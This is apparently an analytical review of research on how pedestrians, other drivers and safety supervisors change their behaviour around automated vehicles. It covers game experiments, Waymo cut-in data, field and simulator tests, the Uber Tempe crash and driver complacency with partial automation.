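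The model fitted best when a collision was treated as only as bad for the pedestrian as a 3-second delay. Someone who weighed them that way would accept a one-in-three chance of being hit to save one second. Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions of seconds for real traffic. They point out that a collision at this speed was unlikely to hurt anyone and that participants knew the passenger could stop the vehicle. The model also counts two players in the same box as a collision even if they don't touch, so the 3 seconds may partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss.

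The passenger had to make three emergency stops. Each time, the participant said afterward that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three incidents are very few, but they are the trial's most direct evidence of exploitation, because these participants took more risk when they knew someone would stop the vehicle for them.

The trial did not test Millard-Ball's prediction, since its vehicle did not always yield. The vehicle played Sequential Chicken, treating a collision as equivalent to a 100-second delay, and participants were told that it might try to pass in front of them. The trial also did not measure learning. Twenty crossings per person might have been enough to show some learning, but Soni and Fox analyzed all the crossings together, and the changing start distance would have made any trend hard to interpret.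 They write that pedestrians quickly learn to push in front of a robot that always stops, but they cite earlier work for this.

### Trust games with people and machines

People could also take advantage of human drivers who always yielded. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested whether people treat a cooperative machine worse than a cooperative person. In their Trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player could then share, giving each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so the second player earned 60 cents more by taking everything than by sharing.

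When the first player had trusted them, 75 percent of second players shared if that player was a person, but only 34 percent did if it was an AI agent. Of the second players, 79 percent had predicted that a human partner would cooperate and 83 percent that an AI partner would, so they had not expected the AI to be less cooperative.

Karpus and colleagues also had 204 people play a version of Chicken, in which both players chose at once. If both gave way, each got 70 points. If only one gave way, that player got 20 and the other got 100. If neither did, both got nothing. 69 percent of people gave way to a human partner and 56 percent to an AI agent, although they again expected humans and AI agents to give way about equally often. The difference was tested with a one-sided test, and would have been only borderline significant in a two-sided one.

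The smaller difference in Chicken is relevant to roads because pushing ahead is risky in both. A player could end up with nothing, and a pedestrian could be seriously injured. In the Trust game, the second player already knew that the machine had cooperated and could take the money without risk. The two games differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with people exploiting machines less when doing so is risky.

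A wish to beat machines doesn't seem to explain the results. In a fourth game, Stag Hunt, a player could beat a cooperative partner only by earning less than they would by cooperating, and people cooperated at similar rates with humans (86 percent) and AI agents (80 percent). Guilt may be part of the explanation, since participants reported feeling guilty about exploiting people but not AI agents. Karpus and colleagues also mention that a self-driving car cannot give angry looks.

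People may not react the same way everywhere. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and compared them with the American participants from 2021.

| Second players in the Trust game who shared | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
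| Japan | 66% | 56% |

The Japanese participants were significantly more willing than the Americans to share with an AI agent. Those who exploited one also felt more guilt, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 0.7 in the United States. The paper's claim that exploitation was absent in Japan is too strong, because although the 10-point difference there was not statistically significant, the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Still, the contrast between the countries is a reason not to assume that pedestrians in Tokyo will treat AVs the way pedestrians in Phoenix do.

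Each person in these experiments played only once, so the Americans were ready to exploit a cooperative machine before they had any experience with it. In traffic, they would still have to learn whether a car yields.

### Crossing in front of automated vehicles

In *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated trucks driving in a close convoy and asked when they would cross. On average, they watched five gaps between vehicles before crossing and accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds. Perceived risk influenced their decision most, and people who trusted automated trucks more saw less risk in crossing.

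This fits the theory that people who trust AVs will cross in front of them more readily. But participants judged only automated trucks, so the study cannot show that people accept shorter gaps in front of them than in front of ordinary trucks. Participants also answered at only one point in time, and those who trust automated trucks may be bolder in general. Participants who often broke traffic rules accepted shorter gaps, which suggests that a bold minority may test the limits first, as the Israeli speeding records also hinted.

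Feeling safe doesn't fully explain pedestrians' willingness to cross in front of AVs. Ye and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Woodman and colleagues in which 28 people encountered a line of four AVs in virtual reality. Participants were more willing to cross in a short gap in a shared space without road markings than on an ordinary road with a sidewalk, although they felt less safe in the shared space. Ye and colleagues consider the sample too small for firm conclusions. They also cite earlier work in which some pedestrians hesitated because an AV can't make eye contact or wave them across, while others acted aggressively because they assumed it would yield.

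Early impressions from real streets suggested that people were hesitant around self-driving cars. A reporter for Tech Brew (2023) took five rides in San Francisco in robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Pedestrians and drivers kept well away from the car and seemed nervous about whether it would slow down for a crosswalk. Perhaps they didn't know the cars yet, in which case Millard-Ball's prediction would apply only after people had watched the cars stop many times.

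To find out, researchers would have to record how close cars are when pedestrians step out, at the same crossings both before robotaxis arrive and for several years afterward. They would also need to compare similar streets without robotaxis, since walking habits change for other reasons. None of the studies described above did this. They show that some people are willing to exploit a machine and that people who trust AVs more tend to see less risk. They don't show that pedestrians in any city have started stepping out in front of closer cars as they got used to AVs.

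### Cyclists who get used to careful cars

Without such records, researchers can still model what would happen if road users did learn. In *The perils of perfect performance*, Thompson, Read and colleagues (2020) simulated 500 cyclists and 2,000 human-driven cars on a grid of 4,356 intersections without traffic lights. Halfway through the simulation, they added 500 AVs that always yielded and never hit anyone.

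Each simulated cyclist learned by a standard rule from the psychology of conditioning:

$$\Delta V = k\,(\lambda - V)$$

$V$ is how strongly the cyclist expects cars to be AVs, $\lambda$ is the highest value $V$ can reach, and $k$ sets the speed of learning. If $k$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 1, $V$ rises from 0 to 0.5 after one step in which the cyclist meets an AV, then to 0.75 and 0.875 after two more such steps. A cyclist who meets no AVs for long enough gradually loses the expectation. The higher $V$ is, the less likely the cyclist is to slow down at an intersection. Cyclists sometimes mistook a human-driven car for an AV and could then ride out in front of a driver who failed to stop.

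After the AVs arrived, conflicts between cyclists and human-driven cars rose from 54.73 to 56.13 per time step, about 2.6 percent. The AVs themselves had no conflicts, so a company that checked only its own cars' crashes would have missed the increase. The increase was small, however. Adding 500 human-driven cars instead raised conflicts by about 15 percent.

In a second experiment, Thompson and colleagues replaced the human-driven cars with AVs one at a time. Conflicts fell, but at first more slowly than the number of human-driven cars, because cyclists increasingly failed to yield to those that remained. After about half the human-driven cars had been replaced, conflicts fell faster because cyclists were stopping less and so met the remaining drivers more often, and those drivers became better at looking out for them.

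The researchers built the learning into their model, so their results show what could happen if cyclists learn this way, but not whether they do. They suggest making AVs easy to tell apart from other cars, but their figures give this little support, since conflicts were about the same when AVs were easiest to recognize (56.15) as when they were hardest (55.86).

### Waymo cars that did not stop

Robotaxis on the road today do not always yield. In late 2024, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler described how approaching Waymos often drove straight past him when he stepped onto a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Fowler recorded more than a dozen such cases in a week. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

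These are one man's recordings, and Ionescu doesn't say how many cars did stop for him. But they show that the premise of Millard-Ball's game did not hold at that crosswalk, because Fowler could not assume that $p$ was close to zero. He and his family also adapted to the cars, but by becoming more careful, and the family concluded that the safest place to be around an AV is inside it.

Waymo's explanation also suggests how pedestrians might learn to be bolder. If the car yields only to people it expects to cross, it may not yield to someone who pauses to look at it, and pedestrians could discover that striding out works better than hesitating. Fowler's recordings can't show whether anyone has learned this. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo has been making its cars more assertive since those recordings.

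SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) describes a CNN investigation of hundreds of incidents, including some in which Waymo cars allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians. The article also notes that, according to Waymo's data, its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. Both can be true, because a car that fails to yield usually hits nobody if the pedestrian stays back.

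Even a car that tries to stop for everyone cannot always do so. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in January after a Waymo hit a child who ran out in front of it. The pedestrians Millard-Ball describes can cross safely only if the car has enough room to brake. A pedestrian who has seen AVs stop many times may learn that they stop without learning how much room they need.

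## Do human drivers treat automated cars differently?

Drivers usually have less to lose than pedestrians when they test an AV's caution. A pedestrian who misjudges an AV may die, while a driver who misjudges a lane change in city traffic will more likely just damage the car. Drivers also get many chances a day, since every gap in front of a car is a possible place to merge. If people exploit AVs' caution on the road, it should show in how drivers merge in front of them.

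### Cut-ins in front of Waymo cars

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines cut-ins in Waymo's public motion dataset, a collection of nine-second recordings from the sensors on its cars. The sensors track nearby traffic, so the recordings show other drivers cutting in on the Waymo and on ordinary cars up to 75 m away. The researchers wrote a program to find both kinds of cut-in in 25,906 recordings. They measured the gap between the back of the car cutting in and the front of the car behind it, at the moment the car cutting in entered the lane.

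| | Cut-ins on a Waymo | Cut-ins on a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap at entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The median gap was 2 m shorter in front of the Waymo, but the two groups overlap a great deal. If we picked one cut-in at random from each group, the Waymo would have the shorter gap about 57 percent of the time. Alhuraish and colleagues still found a difference when they compared only cut-ins where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h (7.51 m in front of the Waymo, against 9.25 m). At 50 km/h, a car covers those distances in 0.54 and 0.67 seconds.

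The shortest gaps show the opposite pattern, since a smaller share of the cut-ins on Waymos left less than 5 m. This matters for a safety proof because behavioral limits concern the extremes, which the median hardly affects. The cut-in limits de Gelder and Op den Camp calculated were also below 5 m, and the Waymo data give no sign that drivers break such limits more often with AVs.

But a proof may also depend on how often people cut in, and the study does not show whether they do this more often to Waymos or to human-driven cars. It found 4.5 times as many cut-ins on human-driven cars. Alhuraish and colleagues attribute this to the Waymo's longer following distance offering fewer opportunities, but a longer gap should offer more. Each recording also contains only one Waymo and may contain many other cars. If the recordings had more than 4.5 other cars within range on average, drivers cut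 in on the Waymo more often than on a typical human-driven car.

### Why the gaps might be shorter

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers deliberately exploit AVs, and that others have come to feel safer in front of them without thinking about it. The gaps could also be shorter for reasons unrelated to drivers' beliefs about AVs.

Waymo's cars tend to leave more room ahead of them, as Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge, and drivers may use it. Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues (2025) show how this could work in *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles*. They recorded 160 people in a driving simulator and used the recordings to set up a computer model of highway traffic. As they increased the share of AVs that kept a cautious 3-second gap, the simulated human drivers changed lanes more often, but they did so less often when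 the AVs kept a 1-second gap. Saljoqi and colleagues note that their model leaves out intentional changes in behavior. The simulated drivers could not learn or form an opinion of AVs. They followed the same rules throughout but had more room to change lanes when the AVs kept the longer gap.

A proof that assumed too few cut-ins would be wrong in either case. But drivers might become bolder over time if they are learning that AVs give way, whereas they have no reason to if they are only using the extra room.

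Differences in speed could also explain the shorter gaps. The median driver who cut in on a Waymo was going 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for cut-ins on human-driven cars. The faster car was in front, so the gap was growing, though Alhuraish and colleagues treat the difference as a higher closing speed and as a sign that drivers expected the AV to make room. At a difference of 6.9 km/h, a gap of 7.58 m grows to 9.5 m within a second. The Waymo was catching up with the other car in only 61 of the 706 cases. Drivers who are pulling away can safely leave less room, and the comparison at similar speeds does not correct for this, because it matched only the speed of the car behind.

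The one cut-in that the paper replays in detail looks far more dangerous than most of the others, although the paper calls it representative. The driver braked after entering the lane, and the gap shrank from 12 m to 5 m with the Waymo closing in at 4.4 m/s. In the two seconds after a typical cut-in, the Waymo slowed by 2.4 km/h, an average deceleration of about 0.3 m/s².

The measurements may also be faulty. Alhuraish and colleagues define the minimum distance as the smallest separation during the whole lane change, so it cannot be larger than the gap at entry. But the median minimum distance is 12.10 m for Waymos and 13.21 m for other cars, well above the median gaps. They may have measured one distance between bumpers and the other between the centers of the cars, which would add roughly a car's length. The median lane change took 0.60 s, barely above the program's 0.5 s minimum, while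 the replayed one took 2.5 s. Either the program timed only a small part of each maneuver, or many of the events were not real lane changes.

The study also cannot show whether drivers' behavior changed with experience. It gives no recording dates, but a paper describing the dataset appeared in 2021, so the recordings are probably at least five years old. Few drivers regularly encountered robotaxis then. Even if drivers did leave Waymos less room, they may have done so from their first encounter.

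### A mock self-driving car in Maryland

In June 2026, NHTSA published a more controlled comparison, *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026). Researchers made 48 trips in a Cadillac on Maryland freeways in 2019. On a third of the trips, the car looked ordinary. On the others, it had "self-driving" written on its sides and back and an illuminated roof sign that read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF."

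The researchers also varied how the car drove. On half the trips, the driver kept both hands in view and let the speed vary a little. On the rest, the driver hid their hands and used Super Cruise, a system that steers and controls speed while a human driver keeps watching. Super Cruise held the lane precisely and never exceeded the speed limit.

The researchers counted a lane change as a cut-in if the other car entered less than 0.6 seconds ahead, about 17 m at 100 km/h. They counted a driver as tailgating after 20 seconds of following at a gap of less than one second.

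| Share of drivers who | No signs | "Automation OFF" | "Automation ON" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in, of those entering the lane | 11.8% | 12.7% | 14.3% |
| Tailgated, of those following | 11.1% | 14.1% | 10.2% |
| Looked at the car for over 2 seconds, of those passing | 2.9% | 28.4% | 30.8% |

Neither the signs nor the driving style made a statistically significant difference to cut-ins, but the study counted only 168 cut-ins, too few to rule out a sizable effect. Across all trips, the counts are consistent with the signs doing anything from reducing cut-ins by 2 percentage points to increasing them by more than 5, a relative increase of nearly half.

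The signs made no significant difference to tailgating overall either. Drivers tailgated significantly less when the sign read "ON" than when it read "OFF," but this was one of many comparisons, and they tailgated the "ON" car about as much as the unmarked car.

Drivers noticed the signs. They took about 4.5 seconds to pass the unmarked car and between 5.5 and 6 seconds to pass the marked one, and people in 28 passing vehicles appeared to photograph it. Drivers were also about twice as likely to move a lane farther away while passing the marked car (4.8 percent, against 2.5 percent for the unmarked one). The long looks may be a risk, since Jenness and colleagues cite earlier research that links looking away from the road for more than two seconds to crashes. The observer who recorded the looks knew when the car was marked, but cameras and sensors recorded the passing times, cut-ins and tailgating.

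No company was testing AVs in the area in 2019, so nearly all of these drivers were seeing what they took to be a self-driving car for the first time. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a novelty. Jenness and colleagues expect that drivers may behave differently once they are used to AVs.

### A field test in the Netherlands

The best evidence that drivers leave less room in front of an AV comes from a Dutch experiment reported in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy et al., 2022). Reddy's doctoral thesis at Delft, *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (2025), gives the details. Eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet 3 km road, where they repeatedly met a Toyota Prius. On some runs the Prius looked ordinary, and on others it had a fake laser scanner on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker.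 The same professional driver drove it at the same speeds every time.

In each run, the participant waited beside the road as the Prius approached. He lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it. Participants let the Prius come significantly closer when it looked automated. They did not actually pull out, so choosing a smaller gap carried no risk.

Participants then followed the Prius for about a minute and overtook it when it slowed to 40 km/h. Before the last three runs with the "automated" Prius, the researchers gave each participant a short text about the car. About half read that it avoided risks and predicted other road users' behavior accurately, and the rest read that it could not always detect its surroundings.

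The reassuring text made participants bolder. They let the Prius come closer than before, and after overtaking it they moved back into its lane an average of 1.3 seconds ahead instead of 1.7 (14 m instead of 19 m at 40 km/h). The warning had no significant effect, perhaps because participants could see a driver who could take over.

Because the Prius drove the same way on every run, participants must have been reacting to what they believed about it. But they were all men, most of them worked in science or technology, and they knew they were in an experiment. The researchers had also shown them pictures explaining how to tell the two versions of the Prius apart, which may have suggested what the study was about.

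Participants may also have learned from repeated encounters. The more often they met the automated version of the Prius, the closer they moved back in to it after overtaking, but only if they had followed it first rather than overtaking without slowing down. This trend is hard to interpret because the later runs came after the texts, and practice may have had the same effect with an ordinary car.

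Participants did not follow the Prius significantly more or less closely when it looked automated. Reddy explains that drivers in front of an AV expect it to keep a safe distance, whereas drivers behind it have to do so themselves. This is also where a safety proof depends most on other drivers, because the AV has to cope with whatever gap they leave.

### Studies of following distance disagree

Other researchers have found that people do follow AVs differently, but their results conflict. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) describes two 2022 studies that both used Waymo's recordings. Wen and colleagues found that drivers left a shorter time gap behind a Waymo than behind a human-driven car, while Chunxi and colleagues found a longer one.

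The data may be part of the problem. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) cites critics who warn that drivers differ from one another and that recordings made by AVs can be biased. For instance, an AV measures the car right behind it at close range but sees many other pairs of cars from farther away.

Drivers may also react in opposite ways that cancel out. In a 2020 field experiment in China, which Reddy summarizes, Zhao and colleagues had ten drivers follow a car that they could recognize as automated on some runs but not on others. Drivers who believed in the technology followed the car more closely when they could recognize it as automated, skeptics stayed farther back, and neutral drivers behaved the same in both cases.

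*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study, reports that drivers kept more distance when more of the trucks were automated. The share of following time they spent at short gaps fell from 28.5 to 18.1 percent. Lasting differences between individual drivers still mattered more than anything the researchers varied.

### Labels, driving style and reputation

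Drivers can take advantage of an AV's caution only if they know that it is an AV and that AVs are cautious. They can learn the first from a label and the second from watching AVs drive or from what others say about them. Reddy and colleagues separated labels from driving style in a simulator experiment with 95 drivers. Participants drove on a motorway and a regional road, then pulled out from side roads at three intersections. On most drives, half of the other vehicles were AVs. Some participants met defensive AVs that followed other cars at a gap of 3.5 seconds, and others met less defensive ones that followed at 1.5 seconds. Each participant did one drive in which these AVs looked like ordinary cars and another in which they were yellow.

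At the intersections, the gaps between oncoming vehicles varied from 3 to 10 seconds regardless of vehicle type, so participants could respond only to a vehicle's color and to what they had seen earlier in the drive.

According to Reddy's thesis, participants who could not recognize the AVs tended to imitate the traffic around them, so they accepted shorter gaps after driving among less defensive AVs than after driving among defensive ones. When the AVs were yellow, participants instead accepted shorter gaps in front of AVs after driving among defensive ones, and wanted longer gaps after driving among less defensive ones. The color let them apply what they had learned on the motorway to each yellow car at the intersection, and they learned it within a drive of 10 to 12 minutes.

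Reddy and colleagues also fitted a model of how likely a driver is to accept a gap of $g$ seconds. For traffic with yellow, less defensive AVs, it gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U}}, \qquad U_{\text{AV}} = -6.88 + 0.85\,g, \qquad U_{\text{human}} = -4.12 + 0.45\,g$$

where $U_{\text{AV}}$ applies if the next oncoming vehicle is a yellow AV and $U_{\text{human}}$ if it is an ordinary car. (The constants are for a driver with an anxious style on the first drive.) Reddy and colleagues conclude that drivers were more willing to pull out in front of ordinary cars, but in their model this is true only for gaps shorter than about 7 seconds. A driver offered 5 seconds accepts 7 percent of the time in front of the AV and 13 percent in front of the ordinary car. At 8 seconds, the figures are 48 and 37 percent. The difference between the two kinds of vehicle also falls just short of the usual standard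 for statistical significance.

Driving style may also matter on real roads. Rahmani and colleagues compared recordings from Waymo's cars with recordings from cars that the ride-hailing company Lyft tested in Palo Alto, California. At intersections where every driver faces a stop sign, they estimated from moment to moment which of two vehicles would arrive first. Human drivers more often went first after being on course to arrive second when the other vehicle was one of Lyft's cars, which were more cautious than Waymo's. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that drivers took advantage of this caution.

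That may be so, but a car that is slow to set off will lose its turn even to drivers who have never thought about AVs. The encounters were also mild. A Lyft car needed to brake at an average of at most 0.65 m/s² to avoid a collision after a human driver crossed first, compared with 0.61 m/s² for a human driver in the same position. The contrast between the companies is less certain too. Rahmani and colleagues compared encounters in which the human went first with those in which the AV did, using a measure that runs from 0 (no difference) to 1. For crossing paths, the difference was 0.184 for Lyft and 0.133 for Waymo. Only the Lyft result was statistically significant, probably because there were more Lyft encounters.

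Automation in a driver's own car can also change how they treat others. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had pairs of people remotely drive small robotic vehicles in a version of the game Chicken. Automatic braking made people more willing to give way. With automatic steering, they did not develop the habit of taking turns, even after the researchers switched the automation off. Both systems were meant to prevent collisions, but only the steering resolved the standoff for the players, so they had less reason to work out a fair arrangement.

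### Can crash records show adaptation?

If drivers are crowding AVs, the effect might show up in crash data. Jenness and colleagues mention early indications that AVs are more likely than other cars to be hit from behind, perhaps partly because they follow the law more strictly than other drivers expect. For example, a driver who assumes an AV ahead will go through a yellow light may hit it when it stops.

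As people get used to AVs, they should make that mistake less often but exploit AVs more often. A count of rear impacts combines the effects of both, so it could stay level while exploitation replaced mistakes. The count also depends on how sharply the AV brakes, as it did for cars with antilock brakes.

Total crash rates have a similar problem:

$$\text{crashes per km} = \text{close cut-ins per km} \times \text{crashes per close cut-in}$$

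If drivers learn to cut in closely in front of automated cars 20 percent more often, but better software halves the chance that a close cut-in ends in a crash, then crashes from close cut-ins fall by 40 percent per kilometer even though drivers have become bolder. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of crashes. The low rate of serious crashes in Waymo's data is good evidence that its cars are safe, but it does not show whether people are changing how they drive around them. Counting close cut-ins would be a more direct way to find out.

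Crash rates also change with the roads the cars use. Waymo suspended its freeway service in November 2026, which could raise or lower its overall crash rate even if every other driver behaved as before.

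## Do people who supervise automation stop watching it?

The person in the driver's seat of an automated car has often agreed to help keep it safe, unlike pedestrians and other drivers. Many cars on sale today have *partial automation*, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. Companies that develop driverless cars have also put trained operators behind the wheel during tests. In both cases, the safety argument includes the assumption that this person will notice if the automation fails and take over within a certain time.

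Suppose a driver can lose $s$ seconds after a hazard appears and still avoid a crash. During a trip of $T$ seconds, he looks away $n$ times, for $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ seconds. If a hazard that the automation can't handle appears at a random moment, the chance that he looks back too late is

$$P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\ \ell_i - s)$$

Suppose a driver can notice a hazard up to two seconds late and still respond in time, and he looks away for a total of one minute in a ten-minute trip. If he looks away twice, for 30 seconds each time, he will respond too late to 9.3 percent of hazards that appear at random moments. With twenty glances of three seconds each, the figure is 3.3 percent, and if no glance lasts longer than two seconds, it is zero. This assumes that he takes in everything he needs to see each time he looks back at the road, which is doubtful if he looks back only for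 an instant.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what went wrong.

The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It also could not account for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

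With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm and to give the operator time to take control. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system active, the car avoided the woman in 17 and slowed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

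Uber was therefore relying on the operator. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding. This estimate is probably too low, because it appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before the impact. A car braking to a stop covers only half as much ground in that time as one that keeps its speed, so an attentive operator would have had about a second more.

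The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened. A car at the speed limit there covers more than 500 m in that time. Before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds, looked up about one second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

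Uber had trained its operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and it could fire them for using a phone. A camera in each car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. Her colleagues had never reported her, and Uber had given her a performance award. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars. That person took notes in the passenger seat, but might also have spotted the hazard or discouraged the operator from using her phone.

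Uber already had evidence that its assumption was unsafe. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, then fired nine and retrained the other nine. It hardly ever checked, so it could not tell how many others were breaking the rule.

### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency. It cites research that found complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial monitoring, as well as its own investigation of a passenger ship that ran aground. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so more reliable automation tends to make people worse at supervising it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), also cited by the NTSB, likewise link complacency to low failure rates.

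It doesn't follow that better automation is more dangerous, because the danger depends on two quantities:

$$\text{missed failures per hour} = \text{failures per hour} \times \text{share that the supervisor misses}$$

Suppose that a driving system fails once in 100 hours and its supervisor misses 10 percent of the failures, which is one missed failure every 1,000 hours. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable, but the supervisor relaxes and misses half of the failures. A missed failure now happens every 2,000 hours, which is twice as safe as before. A safety argument that still assumed a 10 percent miss rate would put the figure at 10,000 hours, which is five times too optimistic. The supervisor has offset part of the improvement, as did the drivers whose car could accelerate faster in Evans and Herman's crossing experiment.

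The Tempe crash doesn't show that the operator became less careful over time. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, but the NTSB analyzed her gaze only on the trip that ended in the crash, and she may have used her phone since her first trip. She also chose to put on a television show, which is different from gradually losing concentration. Researchers have to record the same drivers for weeks to find out whether attention declines with experience.

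### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied volunteers who borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. IIHS reported results for the first ten drivers in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). The researchers later found errors in how they had coded the video and corrected the figures. According to the corrected release, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

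The second figure probably describes a different comparison. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a newer version of the same data, along with data from 19 more drivers. In the second half of the month, the original ten drivers' odds of driving with both hands off the wheel were about 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it, but about 10 times as high as they had been with Pilot Assist in the first half. Hands-off driving with Pilot Assist rose from 0.5 to 6.2 percent of the time.

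Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, so Reagan and colleagues divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of highway time the drivers spent on distractions that occupied their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

| Drivers | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
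|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 2.6 |
| After one update (10) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 3.0 |
| After both updates (9) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 25.9 |

Drivers who had the car before the second update were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, and more distracted with it in the last two. This pattern is consistent with complacency, but the evidence is weak. These 20 people used Pilot Assist for only about an hour and a half in total in the last two weeks. The increase was statistically significant for those who drove after one update but not for those who drove before it.

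The volunteers who drove after both updates provide much more data, and they were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They may have already differed from earlier volunteers, because the researchers had changed their recruitment to find people who often drove on highways. Their training also stressed the automation's benefits, whereas earlier volunteers had heard more about its limits. The newer software may have contributed too, and Reagan and colleagues could not separate these influences.

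It is also possible that these drivers became complacent too quickly for the study to detect. They used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours in the first two weeks, compared with about 12 minutes for the other volunteers. If complacency depends on hours of use, they could have gone through the same change within their first few trips.

Drivers also chose when to turn on Pilot Assist, so some may have turned it on because they wanted to eat or pick up a phone. If they would have done these things anyway, they were probably safer with the automation on, but the assumption that someone is watching would be just as false.

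### Drivers who seemed to pay more attention

Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, found signs that partial automation can make drivers more attentive. Their study, for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, tested 30 drivers in Utah who were new to the technology, using five car models from four makers. Each drove on two highways, with and without automation, then used the car for six to eight weeks and repeated the test.

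During the tests, a device on the driver's forearm vibrated every few seconds, and the driver pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when another task takes up their attention.

| Average response time | First test | After 6–8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight highway, no automation | 431 ms | 419 ms |
| Straight highway, partial automation | 476 ms | 439 ms |
| Curving mountain highway, no automation | 435 ms | 434 ms |
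| Curving mountain highway, partial automation | 483 ms | 479 ms |

Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on, and Strayer and colleagues take this as a sign that the drivers were paying more attention to driving. With experience, the slowdown shrank from 45 to 20 ms on the straight highway but hardly changed on the mountain road. This suggests that drivers relaxed where driving was easy and stayed alert where it was harder.

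However, the slower responses could mean that drivers were working harder to watch the road, that they were thinking about the automation, or that they had become less alert. Recordings of the drivers' brain activity did not help to settle this, because they showed no significant effect of automation on the usual measure of mental workload.

The test setting probably explains much of the contrast with the Volvo trials. A researcher sat in the car during each test, and the driver wore electrodes and had to keep pressing a button, so the driver had little chance to eat a sandwich or look at a phone. The tests show that people can stay attentive when someone is watching them, but a safety argument for a car on sale depends on them staying attentive on an ordinary commute.

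Strayer and colleagues also filmed the drivers during the weeks between the tests, when they used the automation more than 70 percent of the time. As drivers gained experience, the cars issued more warnings and the drivers did more things unrelated to driving. But these activities increased about as much without the automation as with it, so drivers' growing familiarity with the car may explain the change better than reliance on the automation. Drivers also used the automation less when conditions were demanding, which would protect them from some of its failures.

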